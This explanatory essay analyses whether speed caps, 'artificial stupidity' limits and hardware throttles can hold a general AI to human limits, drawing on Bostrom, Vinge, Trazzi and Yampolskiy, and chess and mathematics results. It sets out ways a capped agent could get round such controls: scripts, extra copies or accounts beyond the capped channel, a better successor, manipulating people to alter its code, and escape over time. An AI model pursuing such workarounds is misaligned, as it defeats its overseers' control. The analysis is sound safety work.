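# Whether capping action speed can hold a general AI agent within human limits

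## What a speed cap limits, and three ways to exceed human ability

A speed cap limits how fast an AI agent may act. It is one of a family of proposals for keeping very capable AI systems within human bounds, some of which are called "artificial stupidity". If a machine can do no more in a minute than a person can, people have time to watch it and perhaps stop it. It is less clear whether a cap would hold back a system of general ability, because speed is only one of the ways a machine can be better than a person.

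Suppose an insurance office gives an AI agent the same ordinary software, screens, mouse and keyboard as its claims staff. A program caps the agent's speed by passing on its clicks and keystrokes no faster than a quick typist could make them. The agent understands the claims, the law and the software far better than anyone else in the office. Within the cap, it might get through a colleague's normal day of work with fewer mistakes, or it might spend two minutes on its first morning typing a forty-line script that settles the simple claims without further help and clears the backlog by lunch.

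### Caps, delays and human-paced controls

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that best achieve its goal under the limits it faces. The distinction matters for speed caps because an optimiser given a new limit still searches for the best plan that the limit allows.

An action cap limits how many actions an agent may take in a given time. In real-time computer games, the usual unit is actions per minute, or APM. A reaction delay is an enforced gap between an observation and the moment the agent's response to it takes effect. An agent can have either limit without the other. For example, with a quarter-second delay and no cap, it could send a thousand commands a second, all based on slightly old observations. Neither limit restricts thinking speed, which is how much computation the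 agent does per second. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also lists input and output speed separately from internal processing speed among the advantages of digital minds. More computing power raises both.

A human-paced interface is a set of controls that let an agent observe and act only about as fast as a person can. Building one requires an estimate of human speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gathered measurements from most of a century and put human output at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A professional player of the strategy game StarCraft also produces about 10, and a laboratory subject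 choosing the right response to a signal produces about 5. The rates for speech (39 bits per second) and reading (28 to 45) are higher.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates count only the distinctions that change the result of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses it does not. A program could therefore send more information than a human typist under the same cap on keystrokes. Zheng and Meister note that typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters, because they rely on the redundancy of the language. A program doesn't need that redundancy. On a keyboard of 32 equally likely keys, each stroke carries 5 bits, so a program capped at the typist's 10 strokes a second could send 50 bits per second, five times what the typist sends.

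The figure of 10 bits per second is also disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on their account carries most of a person's information. If they are right, a "human-paced" limit would be much higher for an agent with arms and legs than for one at a keyboard. Human limits on observation are harder still to match. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second, of which the typist's brain uses about 10 bits. An agent that receives the same picture at the same moment may use far more of it.

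All these limits sit between the agent and the world. A designer can instead put the limit into the agent's reward, the score that training teaches it to raise, by deducting points for inhuman behaviour. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, did this for agents in 3D games that shook and spun in ways human players do not. Constrained training usually seeks the highest score that keeps the unwanted behaviour under a fixed limit. Their method instead seeks the least shaking and spinning that keeps the score above a threshold, which they suggest setting at 80% of the best score an unpenalised agent reaches. When the score is well below that threshold, the penalty has almost no weight. The trained agents performed as well as before and shook and spun much less, but they did not stop completely. In one of the games, an agent needs some shaking to collect bananas effectively.

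If the purpose is safety, a penalty on fast action has a weakness: an optimiser will still act fast whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. A cap in the interface, like the one on the StarCraft program AlphaStar, blocks any action over the limit. If the limit is ten keystrokes a second, the eleventh does not go through, however much the agent would gain from it. But the cap limits only the channel where someone installed it. An agent that gains access to another channel, such as a second account or a program that runs outside the capped desktop, acts there at full speed, whereas a penalty can cover every channel that the designers measure during training.

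Designers can also build human limits into an agent's actions. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, recorded people doing four hand tasks, including opening a door and hammering a nail. They cut the recordings into short stretches of movement and compressed these into a fixed list, and their agents could act only by picking from the list. Human judges struggled to tell the resulting behaviour from a person's, and success rates rose. The list restricted how the agents acted rather than how fast, and the recordings also gave them useful hints about how to do the tasks, but the human limit did not reduce their performance.

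### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, the emulation can watch it sink towards the carpet for hours. (Half a second of falling comes to about 83 minutes at that rate, so "several hours" is generous.)

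The cap removes nearly all of this mind's advantage in acting but leaves its advantage in deliberating intact. With the typist's keyboard, it can press only five keys while the cup falls, but it has the equivalent of over a quarter of an hour to consider each one.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) examines how much that remaining advantage is worth. He considers whether people could confine a fast mind by restricting its contact with the outside, and asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited access to data, by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors. Vinge argues that the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's time. The argument assumes that a way out exists and that thinking is enough to find it, which may not hold.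 A prisoner who receives very little new information may run out of useful things to think about long before the years are up.

Bostrom's second form, collective superintelligence, is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A large firm or a field of science is a weak example. Software makes such a system easier to build than a firm, because a copy of a program can include everything the original has learned. Genewein and colleagues expect that a single artificial superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They also estimate that the effective computing power available to AI has been growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would allow ten billion instances for each one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

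A larger group does not fully substitute for a faster thinker. The discussion guide *Superintelligence 5*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter, points out that a group needs a task it can divide and loses some effort to communication. For example, someone who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one person would.

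A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to the definition that Pablo and Leo take from Bostrom in *Quality superintelligence*. The usual comparison is between people and other animals. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, attributes humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Humans did not become dominant by moving faster than their competitors. Vinge illustrates the difference between quality and speed by imagining a dog's mind run at enormous speed. It is doubtful that a thousand years of the dog's own time would produce any human insight.

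Some readers of Bostrom doubt that quality is separate from speed. They argue that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so a mind of higher quality must just be a much faster one. A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* replied that carrying out a procedure and finding the right one are different abilities. This difference matters under a cap, as in sorting a list. A simple method takes on the order of n² comparisons for n items, and a good one takes on the order of n log n. For a thousand items, that is about a million comparisons against ten thousand. A machine limited to ten comparisons a second needs more than a day with the simple method and about 17 minutes with the good one. An unrestricted computer finishes both too quickly for anyone to notice, so in this case a cap makes quality more important.

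An action cap limits how fast a speed superintelligence acts in the outside world, but not how fast it thinks. A reaction delay has the same scope and matters most where events move quickly. A human-paced interface combines the two and may also slow what the agent takes in, which limits its thinking indirectly by giving it less to work on. None of these controls limits the advantage of running many copies unless the cap covers all copies together, and none limits the quality of the agent's thinking. Bostrom notes that the three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks, but that each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind under a cap might therefore use its permitted keystrokes to start more copies or design a better successor.

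### Counting actions

An agent limited to r actions per unit of time can take at most N = rT actions in a period T. At the typist's 10 keystrokes a second, that is 288,000 actions in an eight-hour day. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, a person also puts out 288,000 bits in such a day, or 36 kilobytes, which is less than a small photograph. A minister or a chip designer does a day's work with about that much output.

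N alone therefore says little about what happens. The result also depends on how well the agent chooses each action, on when it spends it and on how much each one sets going. An action cap fixes r. Any change in behaviour by which a capped agent recovers some of what the cap took away is a compensation, and there are at least six:

- choosing better, since the agent can put as much computation as it likes into each action;
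- saving actions for decisive moments. A cap of 600 a minute permits 600 in one second and then 59 seconds of nothing, unless the designer caps the second as well;
- predicting ahead. If commands take effect a quarter of a second late, an agent that can forecast the event sends the command a quarter of a second early. This works for a falling cup and not for a coin toss;
- doing more per action, as with the script in the insurance office. In the same spirit, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* imagines a fast mind that skips slow tests by building one device to work under any of its ten best guesses;
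- running longer. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so an agent that never stops has more than four times a person's N at the same r;
- running more copies, which multiplies N by the number of copies.

A designer can rule out some of these. A limit on total actions keeps an agent from doing more by working longer hours, and a limit shared among all copies keeps it from doing more by running many at once. Better choices and larger consequences are harder to rule out, because counting actions doesn't measure how good they are or how much they affect.

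Better choices can make an agent faster than a person under the same speed cap, but only up to a limit. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must be completed in order. Each attempt at a step takes one action and succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt changes nothing. Each step then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole task takes 100/p. If people and the agent are both capped at 10 actions a minute, a clerk with p = 0.5 needs 200 actions on average, or 20 minutes. An agent with p = 0.95 needs about 105, or ten and a half minutes. Even a perfect agent needs 100 actions, so nobody following these steps can finish in under ten minutes. The simplest argument for a cap is that it sets this minimum time.

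But the floor on completion time depends on the route. If the agent finds a 20-step route for the same task, it needs about 21 actions at p = 0.95, which take a little over two minutes. To hold it to the clerk's 20 minutes, the office would have to cap its rate at roughly a tenth of the clerk's. The office would have to know about the 20-step route to set that cap, and in that case the clerk would be using the route too.

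The example understates the clerk's disadvantage, because a mistake loses only the time it takes. Suppose instead that a single error sends the worker back to the start. The average number of actions needed to complete n steps is then (1/pⁿ − 1)/(1 − p). For 100 steps at p = 0.95, this is about 3,400 actions, which take between five and six hours at 10 a minute. At p = 0.5, it is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, far too many for the clerk ever to finish. When each error erases all progress, a cap at human speed does almost nothing to narrow the gap between the two results.

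A speed cap may limit what an agent achieves or only how it achieves it, and both readings fit some version of this arithmetic. If the cap limits achievement, an agent that has had time to adapt should still fall well short of what it managed without the cap. If it limits only the method, the agent should recover most of its results by taking fewer, better-aimed actions that each do more. A fair test must allow time to adapt, because an agent slowed down suddenly, with no further training or planning, shows the loss before it has had a chance to compensate.

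How strict a cap seems also depends on whether the capped agent is compared with the same agent without a cap or with a person. Cutting an agent from 1,000 actions a minute to 10 makes the same work take a hundred times as long, but with the 20-step route the agent still finishes in about a tenth of the clerk's time.

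## Proposals to slow a general AI to human limits

A cap on action speed does not restrict an agent's thinking. Several proposals for holding a general AI to human limits go further and restrict its computation, memory or hardware. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) offers a useful way to sort them. It describes an AI's capability as a function of the quality of its output and its throughput, the amount of output it produces per unit of time. Slowing a machine reduces its throughput and may also reduce the quality of its output.

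### Artificial stupidity

Game designers often make computer opponents worse on purpose, for example by having an enemy miss its first shot so that the player notices the attack. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, want to do something similar for safety. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with a person's breadth of ability, and they want to make it no more capable than an average person. They propose these limits, which bear on throughput, quality or both:

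| Limit | Human figure | Setting for the AI | Mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | at most 10¹⁷ per second | no more than a person's | throughput |
| Long-term storage | at most 10¹⁵ bits | about 10⁷ bits | quality |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 items | two or three pointers into long-term storage | both |
| Complex images | up to 100 milliseconds each | an enforced delay of about that length | throughput |
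| Decisions | time grows with the entropy of the choice | the same rule | throughput |
| Judgement | systematic biases | 14 chosen biases | quality |

The storage limit of ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, is severe. Alan Turing thought that size practicable for a machine that could pass as human in a typed conversation. A language model with a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, needs 400 times as much even at four bits per parameter. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply that an AGI might store knowledge far more concisely than a brain does. They consider anything above 10 Gb unsafe because an AI could then store a copy of Wikipedia.

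The rule for decisions comes from Hick's law, a 1952 finding in psychology that the time a person takes to choose rises linearly with the entropy of the choice, a measure in bits of how uncertain the outcome is. For n equally likely options, the entropy is log₂ n. Suppose a person watches a row of lamps and presses the button under whichever one lights. Two lamps make a choice of 1 bit, four make 2 bits and eight make 3. If the person needs 0.2 seconds to see and press, plus 0.15 seconds per bit, the three versions take 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 seconds. If one of the eight lamps lights 90% of the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 0.75 bits and the average time to 0.31 seconds.

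Under this rule, a more intelligent machine can act sooner. Entropy depends on what the chooser already knows, so an agent that can predict the next lamp faces almost no uncertainty, and its delay shrinks if the designer calculates it from the agent's own forecasts. Calculating the delay from a fixed table of human expectations would avoid this, but the delay would still be short. The script in the insurance office takes two minutes to type at ten keystrokes a second, so it has about 1,200 characters. If code is as predictable as English, at one bit per character, the rule adds three minutes of decision time to a script that clears the whole backlog.

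The 14 biases are the part of the design aimed most directly at quality. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long plans will take, to stop an AI from planning a takeover. But people with this bias still finish large projects, usually late. The two researchers also expect confirmation bias to keep the AI convinced that it should help humans, which works only if it starts out with that belief. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role, is more promising. It might keep the insurance agent from noticing that the office software can run scripts, but it would also make the agent much less inventive at its assigned work. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of these biases can cause irrational behaviour and call for caution in adding them.

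### Why a human operation count is not a human limit

Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that an AI with limited hardware could match people in speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. They therefore assume that further limits, in software, stop the AI from becoming qualitatively smarter, altering its hardware or buying computing power online. Much of the design's safety depends on this assumption. To prevent self-modification, they suggest a hard-coded ban or encrypted source code. They also argue that an AI of at most human intelligence would be unable to manipulate someone into changing its code. But people of ordinary intelligence often talk others into breaking rules, and the argument holds only if the other limits have worked.

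They also concede that counting operations does not give a sound bound. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and it may not perform even those efficiently. If someone takes two minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, their brain performs about 10¹⁹ operations, at the upper estimate of 10¹⁷ per second. A processor needs only a handful of operations for the same multiplication. An AI limited to as many operations as the brain could therefore far outperform people at any task for which it has a better method.

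The budget is also uncertain. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter journal version of the 2018 paper, cites a lower estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. (The 2018 paper has 100 MIPS, a million times less.) If the true figure is 10¹⁴ and a designer allows 10¹⁷, the AI gets a thousand times the intended computation. *Artificial Stupidity* concludes that designers must also specify the AI's algorithms and structure precisely enough to show that it performs tasks more slowly than people. Anyone who could do that would already understand in detail how the system thinks, and would have better ways to control it than a limit on operations.

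The 2018 paper ends with broader doubts. The design assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks. A ban on self-improvement may conflict with corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction by its operators. Limits this tight may also prevent an AI from being general.

### Is specifying human limits "AI-hard"?

A designer who wants to hold an AI to human limits must first know what they are. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that specifying them completely is "AI-hard". The term draws on complexity theory, where one problem reduces to another if a solution to the second can be used to solve the first. In their definitions, an AI-problem is one that all humans together could solve. It is AI-complete if every other AI-problem reduces to it in polynomial time, meaning the time needed for the conversion grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Their example of an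 AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation, because an examiner can put any problem to the machine as a question. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it.

The argument reduces passing the Turing test to specifying human limits. Suppose a complete specification gives, for every question, how long a person would need and which answers a person would probably give. A program can then pass the test by looking up each question, together with the conversation so far, and giving a likely answer after a suitable pause. So the specification is at least as hard to produce as a program that passes.

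This works, but only because the specification includes the likely answers. An ordinary list of limits would not include them. It might say that nobody types 40 keystrokes a second or multiplies ten-digit numbers mentally in a tenth of a second. A program could use this list to rule out replies that would expose it as a machine, but not to work out what to say. The Turing test therefore does not reduce to the list, which is all that a speed cap requires. Trazzi and Yampolskiy seem to accept something like this, because they go on to recommend particular minimum and maximum values. In their 2020 version, they drop the argument and ask researchers to collect measurements of human limits in one public place.

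The paper's heading for this argument, "Avoiding Superintelligence requires Superintelligence", overstates it. By the paper's definition, humans can solve every AI-complete problem, so the reduction would show that a full specification takes at least human-level ability. A designer with an AGI to restrain already has a system at that level. The difficulty is more serious for designers who want an AI to match people in every respect, including their mistakes, because they need to know the answers people would be likely to give.

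### Too little stunting or too much

In the ninth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean limiting an AI's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Running the AI on slow hardware reduces its throughput, and preventing it from developing a particular faculty reduces its quality. Limiting its data is less dependable than it sounds, because a capable AI may infer a lot from a little. With any of these methods, too little stunting may leave the AI clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, while too much makes it just another piece of dumb software. A summary of the chapter published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, calls the right balance "pretty tricky" to find.

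A good balance may still be possible despite the dilemma. Let u be the lowest capability at which the AI is worth using, and d the lowest at which it can defeat its limits. A safe and useful setting exists whenever u is below d. But nobody knows d beforehand, and a developer who searches for it by raising the AI's capability may discover it by exceeding it. Competition also raises u, because a limited AI is less attractive once somebody else offers an unlimited one. Bostrom also objects that a thoroughly stunted AI, though safe, would not prevent another system from setting off an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of self-improvement), perhaps only slightly later.

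The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* compares such limits to slowing down AI research, which helps for a time but does not solve the problem. It also suggests that this comparison may be too pessimistic, since a limited AI might help people reach a more stable situation. A political scientist in the comments doubted that everyone would cooperate for long enough, given the rivalry between states and between security agencies within each state.

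A single capability threshold oversimplifies, because an AI can be strong in one subject and weak in another. One commenter proposed exploiting this unevenness by blocking dangerous subjects, including chip design and structured programming languages. Another replied that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the AI could build an equivalent language in its own memory. A third preferred to slow communication between all the AI's parts at once. This would resemble a sedative, which acts on the whole brain, whereas blocking subjects would resemble a stroke, after which a patient with some faculties intact may still work out how to dial a telephone. For a general agent, the uniform slowdown looks harder to work around, but it reduces throughput without removing any faculty.

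Bostrom sees a use for hardware limits during development, when they could slow an AI's gains in capacity and let its developers test it at several levels below full strength. This is a more modest use than holding a finished agent to human limits for as long as it runs.

### The same mind on slower hardware

The forum post *Slowed ASI* proposes to keep an artificial superintelligence's quality high and reduce its speed. It combines Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence in one formula:

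Total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

By this formula, a system with ten times human quality at a tenth of human speed has the same total intelligence as one person. The post describes a hypothetical plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten years. People could evaluate such a mind's work at their own pace and intervene if necessary.

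The multiplication assumes that quality and speed can replace each other at a fixed rate. Vinge's example of the sped-up dog casts doubt on this, since two systems with the same total may differ in which ideas they can reach. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a critical review of Bostrom's book, argues that extra speed alone does not produce a superintelligence, because a machine can do anything a ten times faster one can if its users wait ten times as long. By the same reasoning, slowing a machine removes none of its abilities, except where a deadline passes before it finishes.

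Slowing the AI helps the people who check its work, mainly by limiting how much of it they receive. If a plan arrives once a month, they have a month to read it, though more time may not help if they cannot understand it. The author later accepted that a superintelligence confined only by slow hardware would eventually escape, and instead based the case on supervision by faster, weaker minds.

The post suggests computing with DNA, enzymes or chemical reactions, because software cannot push these beyond their physical limits. A commenter replied that slowing an ordinary computer would be easier, though unusual hardware would make it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere. The author agreed that ordinary computers could serve for experiments but doubted that even old ones are slow enough. Calculators from the 1960s already multiply faster than the fastest human calculators, and a more efficient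 design might one day run a model at the level of GPT-4 on hardware from the 1980s. The operation count has the same weakness. The proposal also would not limit the AI's speed at first, because the post expects developers to begin training it on fast hardware and transfer it to slow hardware afterwards.

### Throttling an ordinary chip

Ma and Forzani propose adding circuits to an ordinary chip to slow it on command. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip for AI, and restricted parts of its memory system, including the cache, a small store of frequently used data. A language model processes its input in one phase and generates its output in another. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% in the input phase and 3% in the output phase. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 3% in the input phase and 80% in the output phase.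 An operator could therefore limit how fast a model takes in text separately from how fast it produces it. Most of the other programs they tested slowed far less.

The chip settles into its slower state within about 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. No software on the machine can access the controls, so the throttle is harder to evade than a limit in the AI's own code. It still needs a trigger, which Ma and Forzani leave to other research, and it slows only the chips that have it. Five throttled chips running five copies of the AI can produce as much as one chip did at full speed.

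The throttle also does not bring a model down to human pace. An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second would still write 20. A token is a word or part of one and averages about three quarters of an English word, so 20 tokens a second is about 900 words a minute, more than seven times as fast as the advanced typist.

The throttle directly limits throughput. Ma and Forzani describe two possible results. The AI may deliver work of the same quality much later, or it may keep up its pace by switching to a weaker model, which lowers quality. They count both as successes, since the first gives people time to investigate and the second reduces the threat. An optimiser that controls which model runs will choose the option that hinders its plan less, which is usually the slower, stronger model if the plan can wait a month.

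Under a deadline, lower throughput can reduce the quality of answers even if the model stays the same. Many current models reason by writing out intermediate steps, and they often answer better when they can write more of them. The model in the example can write 6,000 tokens in one minute at full speed but only 1,200 under the throttle, so it needs five minutes to write the same amount when throttled.

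## Chess, Go and mathematics: few actions, each better chosen

In chess and Go, a player must wait for its opponent after each move, which is a stricter action cap than any proposed for AI agents, but it may think as fast as it can until its clock runs out. Throttling a chip, by contrast, slows an AI's thinking without capping its actions.

A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so each choice carries about 5 bits. A win in 40 moves takes about 200 bits, which by Zheng and Meister's estimate is 20 seconds of human output. Capping a chess program at human speed would therefore barely weaken its play.

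### One move per turn

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the Go program AlphaGo, which learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one. A DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones by hand, so the program could act no faster than he could place them.

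AlphaZero followed in late 2017. It started from the rules alone and used one design for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, earlier chess and shogi programs judged positions by rules of thumb people had written for each game. Nobody had found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so a program had to learn its own.

Chess programs have kept improving. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish, a free program, and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. These are Elo ratings, which predict that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record, at 2882. The programs earned their ratings against each other, so the human and computer scales do not match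 exactly. If they did, Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point from every 85 games against Stockfish.

### Thinking between moves

AlphaZero's wins are hard to explain by speed, even though a computer can examine millions of positions in the time a person takes to examine a few. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent, Stockfish, examined 70 million, about 875 times as many. With a minute for each move, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest. Critics objected that the fixed minute and a small memory allowance handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match under more normal conditions, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six.

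A slower searcher can look further ahead if it considers fewer moves at each turn. Suppose a program examines all 30 legal moves at every turn. To look d moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, it must examine about 30ᵈ positions. At Stockfish's rate, it can examine 4.2 billion positions in a minute, enough to look between six and seven moves ahead. A program that considers only the three most promising moves at each turn can look 14 moves ahead with the 4.8 million positions AlphaZero examines in a minute. (Stockfish also discards most moves, so the real difference in depth is smaller.) Making the first program a thousand times faster would let it look only two moves further. The narrow search works only if the program's judgement is good enough that the right move is usually among the three.

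But AlphaZero probably did far more arithmetic than Stockfish, because it ran a neural network on each position. A version of that network with 27.6 million parameters, which applies most of them at each of the board's 64 squares, needs about 3.5 billion operations per position, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ a second at AlphaZero's search speed. Stockfish at the time needed perhaps a few thousand operations per position. The match therefore shows that examining more positions is not enough to win, but it doesn't show that a program can win with little computation. Even so, Trazzi and Yampolskiy's ceiling of 10¹⁷ operations a second is about 350 times what AlphaZero needed.

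A more direct test is to remove the search altogether. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took ten million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working out the opponent's replies.

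In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes, the network earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, it reached only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Blitz also favors the network because it gives people little time to think. When all its best moves looked certain to win, the network sometimes made aimless moves instead of finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among those moves.

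They also held a tournament between programs with and without search:

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. With a gap of 440 points, Leela with search should score about 93% against Leela without it. Even without search, Leela is very strong by human standards, and it rates above the network that played like a grandmaster against human opponents.

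The two versions of Stockfish use about the same total time, because a position has about 30 legal moves and 50 milliseconds on each adds up to 1.5 seconds. One version divides the time equally among the moves, while the other spends it where the search looks most useful. That difference alone makes the second version 224 points stronger. An agent under a limit on thinking could compensate in the same way, by choosing better what to think about.

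Playing without search still takes computation. The network's calculations pass through 16 layers in sequence, and Ruoss and colleagues note that the layers may carry out something like a short search. But the amount of computation is fixed and fairly small, at about 1.3 trillion operations for a typical move. The Leela network BT4 runs only once per position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it won all five games against one human player rated above 2100, which is a small test.

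Most of the fast thinking took place before any of these games began. Stockfish's 15.3 billion estimates for the training data amount to about 8,864 days of running time, or 24 years. A limit on thinking that applied only during play would not have restricted any of that work.

### Proofs short enough to type

In mathematics, too, a small amount of output can be very valuable. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the argument. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*).

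The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, rules that turn each vector into another while preserving addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator has an eigenvector, a vector that it only multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, a part of the space whose vectors stay inside it when the operator is applied. Invariant subspaces let mathematicians break an operator into simpler pieces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*).

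Infinite dimensions are harder. In one example, the vectors are infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, and the operator shifts every number one place to the right and puts a zero in front. This operator has no eigenvector, but the sequences that start with zero form an invariant subspace, because they still start with zero after the shift. The question was whether every bounded operator (one that cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. A closed subspace is one that contains its own limit points. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a bounded operator with no such subspace.

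*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and ran it through three independent checkers. The paper's source file contains 22,064 characters, which an agent capped at the typist's ten keystrokes a second could type in 37 minutes. The formal proof has 3,753 lines, and typing it at 50 characters a line would take a little over five hours.

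Decades of expert work on this problem had not even settled which answer to try to prove, and typing speed was never the obstacle. In the 1980s, Per Enflo built an operator with no invariant subspace on a less structured kind of space. In a 2023 preprint, he argued that every operator on a Hilbert space, the kind of space in this problem, does have one. The new theorem contradicts that claim.

A month earlier, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The conjecture concerns how many times a computer must look at its input, a long string of zeros and ones. A quantum computer can spread one look over many positions, which gives it an enormous advantage on strings with a hidden pattern. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) shows that this advantage mostly disappears on random strings. If a quantum computer answers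 a yes-or-no question with T looks, an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's chance of answering yes on all but a small fraction of strings, and the number of looks it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of T.

The proof works with polynomials because the quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, with values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when the bit flips, averaged over all strings. In PSI's example, 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the influence of bit 3 is only 0.01. The theorem guarantees that some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree, no matter how many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore make progress by reading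 the influential bits and ignoring the rest.

This theorem concerns something like an action cap, since it counts looks at the input but not the computation between them. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most researchers already doubted that such quantum speedups existed. Proving that they didn't was difficult, and in 2019 Aaronson had blogged about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. PSI's system, which used instances of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of its run. Without the number of instances, the amount of computation cannot be calculated from the run time.

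OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a better idea of the computation involved. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the manuscripts came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours of thinking for each problem on which the model made progress.

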